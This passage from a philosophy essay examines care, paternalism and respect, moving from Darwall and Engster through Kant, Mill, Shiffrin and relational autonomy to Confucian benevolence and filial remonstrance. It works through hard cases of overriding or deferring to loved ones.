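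Darwall uses self-sacrifice to argue that a person's welfare is distinct from what she values. If they were the same, she could never make herself worse off overall by pursuing what she valued, except through weakness of will. Yet people often do this for their children or for a cause. He also distinguishes empathy from sympathy. Someone who empathises with a deeply depressed woman imagines how worthless she feels, whereas someone who sympathises with her sees that she matters, even if she can't see it. Joseph Raz, whose own theory of well-being is similar, accepts in *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006) that a life can be good for someone without being the life she thinks good for her.

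Darwall's theory seems to reverse the order of explanation, since we want things for our friends because those things are good for them. He replies that when the deluded novelist's two friends disagree about whether the illusion is good for him, the only thing left for them to disagree about is what to want for him. The theory also looks circular if caring means wanting someone's good. Darwall answers that care is a psychological state that we can identify without defining it.

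Even if both replies succeed, the theory gives a carer limited guidance, because two people can judge from the standpoint it recommends and still disagree. Darwall also argues that people benefit most from activities in which they appreciate things of real worth, such as music or raising children. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a daughter decide how hard to press her father about salt.

Engster amends the theory by adding attentiveness, responsiveness and respect, which care theorists emphasise. Respect makes the biggest difference, because Darwall had kept it separate from care. Engster makes it part of the standard for good care. By this standard, a carer who bullies a friend into better habits has cared badly, even if the friend's health improves.

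An objective standard also carries a risk, because the carer will usually be the one applying it. *Conceptualisations of "good care" within informal caregiving networks for older people* describes family carers in rural South Africa who thought that overriding an older relative's wishes was part of caring well. Some lied or made threats to get a relative to eat or wash. One woman padlocked the gate because her sister, who had symptoms of dementia, had wandered off. The sister took the keys while the woman was asleep, fell on her walk and reached their brother's house hours later with grazes. The woman was right about the danger and may have been right to use the padlock, but other carers could feel just as certain about a lock that nobody needed. Engster can fairly say that an objective standard is different from the carer's opinion, but a family can use that difference only if someone other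 than the carer is in a position to say that the carer is wrong.

### Four hard cases

A retired accountant shows a friend the memoir that he plans to publish with his savings. The friend finds it dull but wants to be liked, so he calls it wonderful, and the accountant remains grateful to him. If "recognises" in the recognition claim means only "regards as", this was care. Noddings can deny that it was, because the friend was thinking about his own popularity and so fails her first condition. Denying it is harder if the friend lied out of real affection, because both of her conditions then seem to hold. By Kittay's test, the lie is also care unless the accountant discovers it. Kittay could ask instead whether the accountant would be grateful if he knew the truth. That is a better question, but the friend could have answered it before he spoke, without waiting to be thanked.

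Under Engster's standard, the friend must ask what he should want for the accountant, and that surely includes the accountant keeping his savings. If no money were involved, the answer would be as open to dispute as it is for the novelist. Respect would then matter more, because a friend who lies to a competent adult about his own work decides for him how much truth he can handle.

Suppose a six-year-old girl with asthma hates her inhaler and screams every evening when her parents bring it out. Kittay's "not yet" seems to suit this case at first, because the girl will probably be grateful by the time she is twenty. But suppose she dies in a road accident at nine, never having thanked her parents for the inhaler. It would still be false to say that they were not caring for her when they gave it to her. Kittay could reply that the girl would have thanked them, but this again replaces her actual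 response with a judgement about how she would have responded.

Under Engster's standard the parents don't have to wait, because anyone who cares for the girl should want her to be able to breathe. But even though the medicine is good for her, they are caring for her poorly if they pin her down every night without finding out whether the taste or the mask is frightening her. Her screaming is a reason to look for another way to give her the medicine, though it doesn't show that they should stop.

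The adult who never forgives is the hardest case for Kittay. During a manic episode, a woman begins giving away everything she owns. Her brother can't talk her out of it, so he calls her doctor, who admits her to hospital against her will. She recovers and agrees that she would have ended up with nothing, but she never forgives him. By Kittay's test, the brother may have been heroic, but he can't claim praise as a carer. The test also implies that the same phone call would have been care if his sister had been more forgiving, which can't be right.

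Under Engster's standard, the brother cared for his sister if the intervention was justified, but she can still have a legitimate grievance. If he told her that they were going out for lunch and then drove her to the hospital, he may have saved her home and still wronged her by deceiving her. She could be right to hold that against him for the rest of her life. In a real case, unlike a philosopher's example, nobody tells the brother that he was justified. His sister's anger is one of the few signs he will get that he may have been wrong, and he will miss it if he has already decided that she is just ungrateful.

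Finally, some people cannot respond at all, such as a woman in a coma whose nurse turns her, washes her and treats her pneumonia. Kittay told Potma that an unconscious person's body can take up care even though the person can't, and that carers can treat the body with dignity. But the woman's lungs can clear without her endorsing anything. If bodily improvement is enough to complete care here, then completion is the kind of objective benefit that Engster looks for, and Kittay has to explain why it isn't enough for the girl with the inhaler. Presumably she would say that the girl has a point of view for her parents to consult. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that acceptance matters when the person can give it, and that care can exist without it when they can't.

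Noddings was right, though, about how hard it is to go on without a response. Van der Weele (2025), in *‘Why Bother?’*, did fieldwork with people who look after those with profound intellectual disabilities, and found that uncertainty about the other person's mind always threatened to make carers doubt the purpose of what they were doing. They kept the doubt away by "placing people into life", which meant imagining them as participants in shared everyday life. Imagining this may keep a carer patient and gentle in her tenth year, but it can't correct her when she is wrong. Engster's standard at least gives her things she can check, such as whether the person is in pain. If she misreads even those, the person can't complain, and the mistake may last for years unless somebody else visits often enough to notice it.

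## Liberal respect: helping people on their own terms

Most adults, unlike the woman in the coma, can say when a carer gets something wrong. Liberals think the carer should treat what people say as more than evidence of what is good for them. This view is compatible with helping people, though critics sometimes take it to mean leaving them alone. Kant, who was as strict about respect as any philosopher, thought that everyone has a duty to help others, and he explained in some detail how to do it without taking over.

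### Love and respect in Kant

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant compares people to physical bodies, which attract and repel one another. People should come closer out of love and keep their distance out of the respect they owe one another. If either force failed, he says, nothingness would swallow the whole moral world. He understands love as a policy of benevolence more than a feeling, and respect as limiting one's self-esteem out of regard for other people's dignity.

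Sanchez Borboa (2023), in *Kant and the Balance of Moral Forces*, takes the comparison to be more than a figure of speech. Kant argued in his physics that bodies would scatter if they only repelled one another and collapse together if they only attracted one another. Sanchez Borboa thinks Kant makes the same argument about people. We might picture neighbours who never pry but also never help, or a family in which nobody may close a bedroom door. Kant finds the right balance in perfect friendship, which unites two people through equal love and respect.

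The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks Kant exaggerates the opposition between love and respect, and she seems to be right. The mother in Noddings's example, who says nothing while her angry son works things out, keeps her distance out of love, and a man who visits a disgraced colleague when everyone else avoids him comes closer partly out of respect. *Love First* goes further, describing respect as the minimal approximation of love for everyone and deriving the case against paternalism from that ideal. If the derivation works, letting someone decide is a modest way of loving them, and Darwall separated care from respect too sharply.

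Baron and Fahmy explain what Kant's duty of love requires in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*. Everyone must aim at their own perfection and other people's happiness, but has no duty to aim at their own happiness or other people's perfection. People already want their own happiness, and they can't perfect another adult because a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own idea of duty. Friends can help someone become more patient, but that person has to take charge of the effort.

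Kant is equally firm that doing good to people means serving their own idea of happiness. "I cannot do good to anyone in accordance with my concepts of happiness," he writes, excepting only young children and the insane. Suppose a son gives his mother a cruise because he would love one, when she wanted somebody to mend the kitchen tap. He has been generous, but he has not benefited her in Kant's sense.

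Baron and Fahmy argue that Kant's duty to help others "in need" extends beyond emergencies, because he also describes it as a duty to make other people's ends one's own. Kant thinks happiness depends on each person's choices, including careers and hobbies, and people can rarely achieve such ends alone. Someone who helps a retired plumber learn the accordion therefore does what Kant recommends, though Bubeck would call this a service rather than care.

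The helper keeps some freedom too. Kant lets her refuse people what they think will make them happy if she disagrees and they have no right to it. She must not adopt their immoral ends, or tempt them into anything that would later trouble their conscience. She also has latitude about how much to do, and may do far more for people she loves than for strangers. (Baron and Fahmy think Kant may allow her to decline only for the sake of another duty, but they admit the passage is obscure.) So a confidant who thinks the woman is wrong to break with her mother has no duty to write the message.

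Kant also noticed how easily help can humiliate. He thought that a rich man who makes a poor man feel indebted has not truly benefited him. The giver should act as though the poor man honours him by accepting, or, better, give in complete secrecy. Kant adds that the giver may be rich only because an unjust government favoured him, in which case it is doubtful whether his gift counts as beneficence. The advice about secrecy conflicts with Kittay's view that help must be taken up as care to be care, since people can't take up a gift in this way if they don't know anyone gave it to them. But it seems perverse to tell an anonymous donor who pays off a widow's rent arrears that this was not yet care.

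Someone who helps people on their own terms can still feel sympathy for them. Kant thinks people have a duty to cultivate their sympathy, and so should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them to spare their own feelings. Benjamin Vilhauer argues that Kant is committed to the stronger view that people should suffer with a friend even when they can do nothing to help. Vilhauer's reason is that we ought to adopt a friend's ends as our own, even ends that are merely permissible, and we need sympathy to do so. A friend who has adopted the plumber's end of playing the accordion will be sorry when arthritis makes it impossible, even if nobody else cares whether the plumber plays.

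### Mill and the unsafe bridge

When people act on a mistake, it is unclear what helping them on their own terms requires. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defends what philosophers now call the harm principle: society may interfere with an adult's freedom of action only to prevent harm to others, not merely for his own good.

Mill then imagines a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill argues that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him but let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

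A message like the woman's is rarely like Mill's bridge case, because there is nearly always time to talk. Suppose the confidant knows that a cousin made up the words that the woman's mother supposedly said to start the quarrel. The confidant should tell the woman at once, and this would hardly count as interference. If she is shaking with rage at midnight, asking her to wait until morning also fits Mill's exception. But once she is calm and knows about the cousin, whether to send the message is her decision.

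Mill thought one may reason with a man about how he lives, plead with him, and press advice on him that he hasn't asked for, so long as he remains the final judge. His reasons were partly practical, since each person usually knows his own circumstances best and cares most about them. But he also held that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", so a better plan could lose some of its value if somebody else imposed it.

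Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, developed a general position from cases like the bridge. Soft paternalists would stop the man only to find out whether he knows about the bridge and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him, even if he means to die. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him even then. *Revisioning Care Ethics as a Critical Framework* (Kenofer, 2022) reports that Feinberg thought soft paternalism is not really paternalism, because it aims to help a person carry out his real choice.

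The phrase "real choice" can be misused. Feinberg meant to rule out choices affected by problems such as delusion, coercion or factual error, which one can usually check for. But a worried brother can persuade himself that his sister would never really choose to live on a boat, and then interfere as much as a hard paternalist would while believing he is only protecting her freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If a motorist prefers safety to convenience but can't be bothered with a seatbelt, a weak paternalist would make her wear it, because her behaviour defeats her own aim. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he truly prefers the wind in his hair, because the paternalist considers that preference foolish. The brother is worried about his sister's ends, so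 he would have to defend strong paternalism openly and couldn't justify himself by pointing to her confusion.

### What makes an act paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote that entry, proposes three conditions for paternalism. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if:

1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent; and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

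Dworkin admits that the condition about interference is hard to apply. He imagines a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, and so leaves her share to her brother to spend in her interests. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what her father has interfered with. Yet many people in her position would feel that he had treated her like a little girl.

The definitions differ more sharply on an example from Seana Shiffrin, to which Kenofer adds names. Bob asks his acquaintance Alice, a skilled carpenter, to help him build some shelves. Alice thinks Bob relies on her too much and ought to learn to do such things himself, so she refuses without telling him why.

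By Dworkin's conditions this is probably not paternalism, since Bob had no right to Alice's help and is as free as he was before. It also isn't what Feinberg calls presumptively blameable paternalism, which is forcing capable adults to do or not do things for their own good. John Kultgen, who prefers the word "parentalism", would probably disagree. In his view, someone acts parentalistically if she intervenes in another person's life for that person's benefit, and would do so whether or not he authorised it. Kultgen even counts rational persuasion, because people often don't want to be made to face facts. So Alice would be acting parentalistically even if she explained herself and talked Bob into building the shelves alone.

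Shiffrin thinks that whether Alice is being paternalistic depends on whether she explains herself. She defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly theirs to control, because one thinks one's own is better. If Alice gives her reasons and persuades Bob, she treats him as someone who can weigh them. If she refuses in silence so that he will be forced to learn, she has decided what he should aim at and bypassed his judgement to bring it about. On Shiffrin's view, this wrongs Bob by insulting him, even if Alice doesn't limit his freedom.

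On Shiffrin's account, paternalism doesn't require concern for the other person's welfare either. She imagines a speaker at a seminar who is struggling to formulate a question, and an impatient colleague who interrupts to put it more elegantly. The colleague may care only about hearing the question asked well, but she has still taken over something that was his to do. That seems to capture what is annoying about her, though some people would call it rudeness and keep "paternalism" for cases where someone means to do good.

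Kenofer agrees with Shiffrin that what matters is how people relate to each other, but he thinks we can't learn enough about that from one refusal. Alice may say she is busy because Bob has shouted at her whenever she has raised the subject before, and this is safer. Or she may just be tired. Tiredness is no objection to Shiffrin, since Alice would not be acting on a belief that she knows better. The shouting is a better objection, because Alice then does think she knows better, but she hardly owes Bob an explanation that will get her abused.

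Kenofer defines paternalism as controlling someone, or trying to, in order to benefit them in a way the controller considers important. Control takes time, so we have to look at the history of a relationship. A parent who sometimes refuses a child ice cream after dinner isn't being paternalistic, but one who never allows it may be. A friend who argues against a plan once is just arguing, but Kenofer thinks the conversation can become a form of control if the friend raises it every week after hearing a clear answer, hoping to wear the other person down. This is a useful correction to Mill, who says little about when pressing advice on someone has gone on long enough.

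The definition works less well for strangers. If a hospital doctor meets a patient once and tells her that her tumour is harmless so as not to frighten her, they have no history to examine. Kenofer could answer that doctors as a profession have power over patients, and that this doctor used it. But then a single act can be control after all, and we identify what he did wrong by asking Shiffrin's question of whose judgement replaced whose.

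Shiffrin's account also has to fit with Kant's permission to refuse. A confidant might decline to write the woman's message because they dislike the task or because the mother is a friend. Neither reason implies that the confidant judges the woman's life better than she does. But refusing in order to stop her from sending the message is paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition, and pretending to be busy makes it worse. Saying "I think you'll regret this, and I don't want to be the one who writes it" avoids the insult and leaves her free to find someone else.

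### Sharing another person's ends

A person can avoid paternalism without caring much about anyone. Kyla Ebels-Duggan's *Against Beneficence* (2008) describes more fully what a respectful person does for someone she loves. Ebels-Duggan uses "beneficence" to mean promoting another person's welfare, so despite the title her own view is close to Kant's. She argues that love between adults involves sharing the other person's ends and accepting that person's authority over what those ends are.

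Suppose a 45-year-old dentist wants to sell her practice and open a bakery, and her brother expects this to leave her poorer and more tired. If love aims at her welfare, he should work out which life would be better for her and help her towards it. He would then support the bakery only if he judged it to be the better life. If love means sharing her ends, the bakery becomes partly his concern too, so he helps her look for ovens and worries about the lease. She decides whether a bakery is worth wanting, but he can still tell her that the rent is too high, because he now wants the bakery to survive.

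Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, place Ebels-Duggan among philosophers who separate love from care, where care means seeking another's good. J. David Velleman goes furthest, modelling love on respect and treating it as an attitude towards the beloved that doesn't aim at any result. Stern and Watts contrast this with Kierkegaard, whose title *Works of Love* suggests that love involves action. Ebels-Duggan's version seems more plausible than Velleman's, because a brother who shares his sister's ends has plenty to do under her direction.

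Her view also better explains mutual love. If two friends each aim only at the other's welfare, and each trusts their own judgement about it, every decision can become a contest in self-sacrifice. Each insists on the restaurant they think the other prefers, and neither gets to eat where they want. Friends who share ends can let each other have preferences, and can accept kindness without feeling that they have lost.

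This account runs into trouble when someone badly harms herself in pursuing an end. The dentist might work eighteen hours a day, ignore chest pains and say that the bakery comes first. Her brother can appeal to another of her ends by reminding her that she also wants to see her children grow up. Usually that will be enough. But if she has thought about it and still ranks the bakery above her health, he has to choose between respecting her authority and protecting her life, and most people would doubt his love if he found the choice easy. Concern for her welfare seems to be part of loving her, even when he has no right to act on it. This suggests that Ebels-Duggan has described how we should treat the decisions of adults we love, but has left out some of what we want for them.

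Sharing ends can also be lopsided. A husband may assume that his wife will adopt his career as a joint project, and never ask what career she might have had. Sicilia argues that partners who aim to share a life can't properly love each other without some sensitivity to fairness. Ebels-Duggan can accept this, because her account applies to both partners, and this husband shares none of his wife's ends.

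### Respect as an excuse for neglect

The widower's elder son, who never looked in the fridge, could say in his defence that he respected his father's word. Critics suspect that in practice liberal respect often lets people feel principled about doing very little.

A Kantian can reply that the son did not advance any of his father's ends. The father wanted to cook for himself and to have company at lunch, and his son never found out. Respect would have prevented the son from taking over the kitchen, but it gave him no reason to stay at home. Someone who makes another person's happiness his end has to learn what that happiness consists of, which takes the kind of attention Noddings describes. Arguably, liberals have said too little about how to do this, and care ethicists have explained it better.

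The objection is stronger when the person really does refuse help. An old man might let his house fill with rubbish, understand that he could fall or start a fire, and turn away everyone who offers to clear it. If a fire would spread next door, the harm principle allows his neighbours to act. If he is endangering only himself, a consistent liberal can keep visiting, offer to clear one room, and find out whether he is ill or ashamed, but must leave the rubbish where it is if he still refuses. Some people in his position will die who would have lived if their neighbours had been allowed to force their way in. Liberals have to accept these deaths, but they can add that a rule allowing forced entry would also apply to many people who were right to keep their neighbours out.

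### Choices shaped by oppression or fear

Deferring to what people want is less attractive if someone else has shaped their wants to suit himself. Suppose the woman's boyfriend has been telling her for months that her mother is poisonous, and sulks for days whenever she visits her mother. She now says calmly that she wants to end contact. A confidant who simply writes the message may be helping the boyfriend isolate her.

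Philosophers discuss a related problem, adaptive preferences, which people have fitted to poor options. Jon Elster's model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum gives a graver example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, apparently thinking that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. In a 1973 essay, Thomas Hill imagined a wife who is happy to serve her husband in everything, forms few wishes of her own, and gives those little weight.

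Liberals can deal with fear fairly directly. Feinberg's test excludes choices made under coercion, so a confidant has good reason to see the woman alone and ask what would happen if she changed her mind. The wife in Hill's example is a harder case, because nobody is threatening her and she would say she is content. Hill's answer is Kantian. He thinks she fails to appreciate her own equal moral standing, and so consents to treatment she doesn't realise she could refuse.

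It would be dangerous to discount what such people say for this reason. Everyone adapts to what they can get, and a man who stops wanting to be a concert pianist at thirty is usually being sensible. Elizabeth Barnes points out that people use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good, when the main evidence that their judgement is faulty is the assumption that disability must be bad. Serene Khader thinks adaptive preferences are real and often harmful, but she argues that people who have them can usually deliberate well, and that anyone who wants to help should involve them in deciding what to change.

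The most respectful response is often to improve the options and then ask again. Someone could offer Vasanti a room, some money and a lawyer without first deciding that her preference to stay was not really hers. If she leaves, a lack of options probably explained much of her staying. If she stays, the offer can remain open. This won't work when the danger is immediate, or for the wife in Hill's example, who already has somewhere to go and doesn't want it. A friend can probably only keep asking her what she would like and give her more time than usual to answer.

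### Relational autonomy

Many feminists and care ethicists make the more basic objection that the independent chooser of liberal theory doesn't exist, because everyone learns what to want partly from other people. Kenofer thinks this error affects even the definitions of paternalism. If we assume that interference is what needs justifying, being left alone seems like a person's natural condition and ordinary conversation seems suspect, as it does in Kultgen's account.

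Some feminists responded by revising the idea of autonomy instead of giving it up. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several such proposals in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). They use the title for a range of views that people are socially embedded and partly formed by their relationships and social position, including sex, race and class. Women have particular reason to want autonomy, since others have so often denied it to them, but they need a version that doesn't treat depending on people as a defect.

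Relationships can make a person more or less autonomous. A girl whose parents asked for her opinion at dinner, and sometimes changed their minds because of it, has practised forming opinions. A man whose wife corrects everything he says may stop trusting his own memory. Some theorists go further and count social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, denies that a contented slave is autonomous, however carefully he has reflected on his life, because someone else can decide at any moment how he must live it.

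Theorists disagree about whether an autonomous person can choose subservience. Marilyn Friedman holds that she can, provided that she has reflected on what she cares about and acts on it without coercion or manipulation. This is a procedural view because it sets conditions only on how a person chooses. Stoljar thinks such views miss what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous. She discusses women who risked unwanted pregnancy partly because they had absorbed the norm that a decent woman doesn't plan to have sex. They weighed costs and benefits, so they might pass a procedural test, but the norm had distorted what they counted as a cost.

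Stoljar's diagnosis is convincing, but it would be risky for a helper to rely on it alone. A social worker who decides that a client's religious modesty is an oppressive norm could treat every refusal as a symptom of oppression. Friedman's view gives the client more protection. Perhaps Stoljar's view can guide what a society should change, while Friedman's guides what one adult may do to another. A helper can then respond to oppression by arguing or offering alternatives, without claiming the right to overrule the person she thinks is oppressed.

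Relational autonomy answers the complaint about the independent chooser. A patient who wants her sister in the room when the doctor explains her options is no less autonomous, and may think more clearly with her there (although Confucian writers on medicine would give the family its own say). To reach her own decision, the woman with the boyfriend needs other people to talk to who will still speak to her if she disagrees with them. She doesn't need to be free of all influence, which nobody could be. If her boyfriend has driven most of those people away, one of the more useful things the confidant can do is remain someone she can talk to after she has sent the message.

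## Confucian benevolence: care shaped by roles

Before helping a person, Confucians consider the helper's role as well as the liberal question of what the person wants. In their view, a daughter, a friend and a government minister owe different kinds of help, and have to behave differently when the person they care for is making a mistake.

The best-known source is the *Analects*, some five hundred short passages about Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his disciples. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, explains that followers assembled the book over two or three centuries, and that modern scholars think little if any of it reliably records his words. The Confucius of the *Analects* is partly his followers' creation, which may be one reason his views there are not always consistent.

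### Loving others, starting nearby

In *The Analects*, disciples repeatedly ask Confucius what *ren* is, and his answers vary. He tells Fan Chi that it is "to love all men", or "Cherish people" in Eno's translation.

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, asks whether someone who brought benefits to the whole people would count as *ren*. Confucius says that this would take a sage, and that even the legendary kings Yao and Shun would fall short of it. He says that a person of *ren* who wants to establish himself and get on helps others do the same. The method is to "proceed by analogy from what lies nearest by" (6.30 in Eno's edition, 6.28 in some others). A doctor follows this advice when she remembers how badly she once needed a good reference and takes trouble over the one she writes for a trainee.

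In 12.2 Confucius gives another disciple the negative version: don't do to others what you would not want yourself. Even this version, which sounds easier, is hard to live by. When Zigong says elsewhere that he would like to live this way, Confucius tells him he hasn't reached that level yet.

Both versions take the helper's own wishes as a guide, so a son might give his mother a cruise when she wanted her tap mended. A Confucian can answer that the son drew the wrong analogy. He would not want a present chosen to suit somebody else, so he shouldn't give her one. This is a good answer, but it helps him only if he knows his mother well enough to choose differently. The method must be less reliable with strangers.

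*Ren* doesn't require gullibility either. The disciple Zai Wo asks whether a person of *ren*, on hearing that someone had fallen down a well, would jump in after him. Confucius, irritated, replies that a good man can be deceived but not made a fool of.

### The child at the well

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, argued that everyone starts out with some concern for others. He imagines a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and distress, and not because they hoped to befriend the child's parents, wanted their neighbours' praise or disliked the sound of screaming. The suddenness matters because it leaves no time to calculate. Mencius does not say that everyone would run to help, and his argument doesn't depend on that.

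Mengzi treats compassion as the beginning of *ren*. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) calls such beginnings "sprouts" and explains that each can grow into a virtue: compassion into *ren*, shame into righteousness, deference into *li*, and the ability to approve and disapprove into wisdom.

Mencius shows what growth might involve in a conversation with King Xuan of Qi. Servants had been leading an ox past the king to slaughter, and he couldn't bear its whimpering, so he told them to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius thinks the king pitied the ox because he had seen it, and hadn't seen the sheep. He argues that a king who can feel for an ox can feel for his own hungry people. The king fails to do so because he is unwilling, like a man who won't rub an old person's aching joints, and not because he is unable, like a man who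 can't carry a mountain across the sea. Mencius tells him to treat the old people in his own family properly and then extend that treatment to the old people in other families.

The story also suggests why extending compassion is difficult. Mencius adds that a gentleman keeps away from the kitchen because he could not bear to eat an animal whose cries he had heard. The king could likewise keep collecting taxes without pity by staying out of the villages. He probably needs to go and see his subjects before he can feel for them as he felt for the ox.

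Scholars disagree about how long the growth should take. The blog post *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6* describes one common reading, on which a person cultivates compassion until it gradually becomes full benevolence. Mencius's story of a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to make them grow fits that reading. But Mencius also tells the king that he already has the ability and isn't using it, which fits less well. Perhaps both are true, since anyone can do one kind thing today, but becoming reliably kind takes years.

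Xunzi, writing in the next century, thought that people are born selfish and learn to be good from teachers and ritual. Another blog post, *Analects 1.6, and how Confucius envisioned moral progress*, argues that Confucius too usually pictured progress as absorbing patterns from outside. It attributes the idea that people grow from a root they already have to Mencius and to Confucius's disciple Youzi, who saw filial piety as such a root. The post allows that the two pictures can combine, as when the hero of *The Karate Kid* spends hours waxing a car for his teacher and later finds that he has learnt karate moves. Similarly, a boy whose parents make him write thank-you letters may come to feel the gratitude he has been expressing, and then write one without being told.

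### Form, reverence and graded love

The letters are a small example of *li*. Eno explains that the term covers everything from court ceremony to daily etiquette and how one behaves when alone. In 12.1 of Chinese Notes' *The Analects of Confucius*, Confucius defines *ren* as "To subdue one's self and return to propriety", where "propriety" translates *li*.

Confucius never ate his fill beside someone in mourning. A visitor who follows this rule doesn't have to work out for himself how to be considerate to a widow, and she can tell what he means by it. But Confucius also asks what use ritual (*li*) could be to a man without benevolence (*ren*), and he says that at a funeral grief is a better guide than the ritual rules. The rules can also give way in emergencies. *Of One Mind or Two?* (Lai, 2008) compares the child at the well with a passage about a drowning woman. *Li* forbade a man and a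 woman to touch hands when passing things, but Mencius calls a man a wolf if he would not reach out to save his drowning sister-in-law.

Confucius applies all this to parents in *Analects* 2.7, where he complains that people now call a son filial if he can keep his parents fed. But people also look after hounds and horses, he says, and "Without respectful vigilance, what is the difference?" In the next passage he says that the hard part is the expression on one's face. The widower's sons pay for his lunches but never come to one, so by this standard they give him much the same care that a conscientious owner gives an animal.

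A son owes this reverence to his father because he is his father, whereas everyone owes Kantian respect equally to everyone. In return, the father owes his son a good upbringing and a good example. Reverence doesn't require the son to let his father make every decision. Confucius tells a nobleman that being filial means never disobeying, but later explains that he meant serving one's parents according to *li*, a standard the parents did not invent.

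Confucians think love should depend on relationships because duties do. They expect people to love their families most, and strangers less but still genuinely. Their rivals the Mohists argued for impartial concern. Mencius asked whether one Mohist really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's.

Care shaped by roles can harm outsiders. A local lord boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own district fathers cover up for sons, and sons for fathers. Many people would forgive a son for staying silent, but his silence doesn't help the sheep's owner. Mencius likewise praises Shun for giving land and a title to his murderous half-brother, since anyone who loves a brother wants him to be rich and honoured. When a student asks what the people living there had done to deserve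 this, Mencius explains that Shun sent officials to govern the place so the brother couldn't mistreat them. Mencius evidently saw that Shun still had obligations to everyone else.

### How to tell a father that he is wrong

Confucians care about a person's character as well as their comfort, so they need a way to correct people they love, called remonstrance (*jian*). Andrew and LaFleur, in *Remonstrance*, translate one dictionary's definition as "straight words to awaken people". The critic reminds a superior, with ceremony and deference, of something the superior already knows to be right. Criticizing a superior could be very dangerous. Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty made the historian Sima Qian choose between death and castration because of his opinions on a border conflict. Sima Qian chose castration so that he could finish his history.

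When advice or protest fails, the right response depends on the relationship. Confucius says that friends should advise each other loyally but stop if it doesn't work. Mencius thinks that ministers unrelated to the ruler should protest repeatedly and resign if he ignores them, while ministers from his own family may depose him as a last resort. A child can't resign, and the texts disagree about what a child should do.

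In chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, the disciple Zengzi asks whether obeying his father is enough to make a son filial. Confucius twice exclaims, "What words are these!" (James Legge's translation, in Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*). He says that a king with seven ministers who would remonstrate with him could keep his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that a father with one such son "would not sink into the gulf of unrighteous deeds". The son should speak up partly for his father's sake, because doing wrong is bad for the person who does it. But Confucius doesn't tell Zengzi what to do if the father won't listen.

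In Eno's translation of *Analects* 4.18, a son who has urged his parents several times without success should "maintain respectfulness and do not disobey", and go on working for them without complaint. The Chinese is ambiguous about what he must not go against. Most scholars think it is his parents' wishes. A minority think it is his own purpose, so he stays respectful but keeps looking for another way to persuade them. If a woman's father were about to lend his savings to a swindler, on the majority reading she would warn him politely a few times and then help him make the loan. On the minority reading, she might ask his oldest friend to help change his mind.

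The *Ritual Record*, a compilation of texts on *li*, contains conflicting views on whether a son should protest his parents' faults. One chapter says that a minister should oppose his ruler openly, but a son should conceal his father's faults and not oppose him. Another says that a son should admonish his parents with a gentle voice and a mild face. If they beat him until he bleeds, he must not resent it.

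Mencius 4A18 explains why a child should be so careful, though it begins with the father. Asked why a gentleman does not teach his own son, Mencius says that a teacher has to insist on what is correct. When the son fails, the father gets angry, and the son starts to think that his father doesn't practise what he preaches. For this reason, Mencius says, the ancients taught one another's sons. He adds that fathers and sons should not demand goodness from each other, because this can estrange them, and nothing is more unfortunate than estrangement. A father who leaves the teaching to someone else is caring for his son by protecting their relationship, and the son loses little because he can learn just as well from his uncle.

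Avoiding correction does more harm when the father is the one who needs it, because he may have nobody else to tell him. Xunzi gives the clearest guidance here, naming three cases in which a filial son disobeys: when obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to behave like a beast. So a daughter may refuse to give her father the car keys if he can no longer see well, or refuse to support his false insurance claim. Xunzi quotes a proverb, "Follow the Way, not your lord. Follow *yi*, not your father", where *yi* means what is right.

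Xunzi still gives a child less freedom than a liberal would. In his first two cases the son disobeys for his parents' good, and in the third because the act is wrong. None of the three clearly covers a daughter who wants to marry a decent man her father dislikes. Shun did marry without telling his parents, but Mencius excuses even this on filial grounds, because they would have refused and a son fails his parents most seriously by having no descendants.

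### Does remonstrance protect anyone from a bad parent?

Modern Confucians often cite these passages when critics accuse the tradition of teaching blind obedience. Sarkissian (2023), in *How Remonstration Fails*, thinks that the defence does not work. His argument has four premises:

1. Some people are reprehensible and hard to love.
2. Some of them are parents.
3. Some of those parents will demand loyalty and service from their children.
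4. Plausibly, the Confucian tradition tells the children to love, respect and finally yield to them.

Sarkissian concludes that Confucianism plausibly demands unjust obedience from such children. The first three premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the fourth. He thinks he needs only enough passages from prominent texts to support it, because nobody should expect so long a tradition to be entirely consistent.

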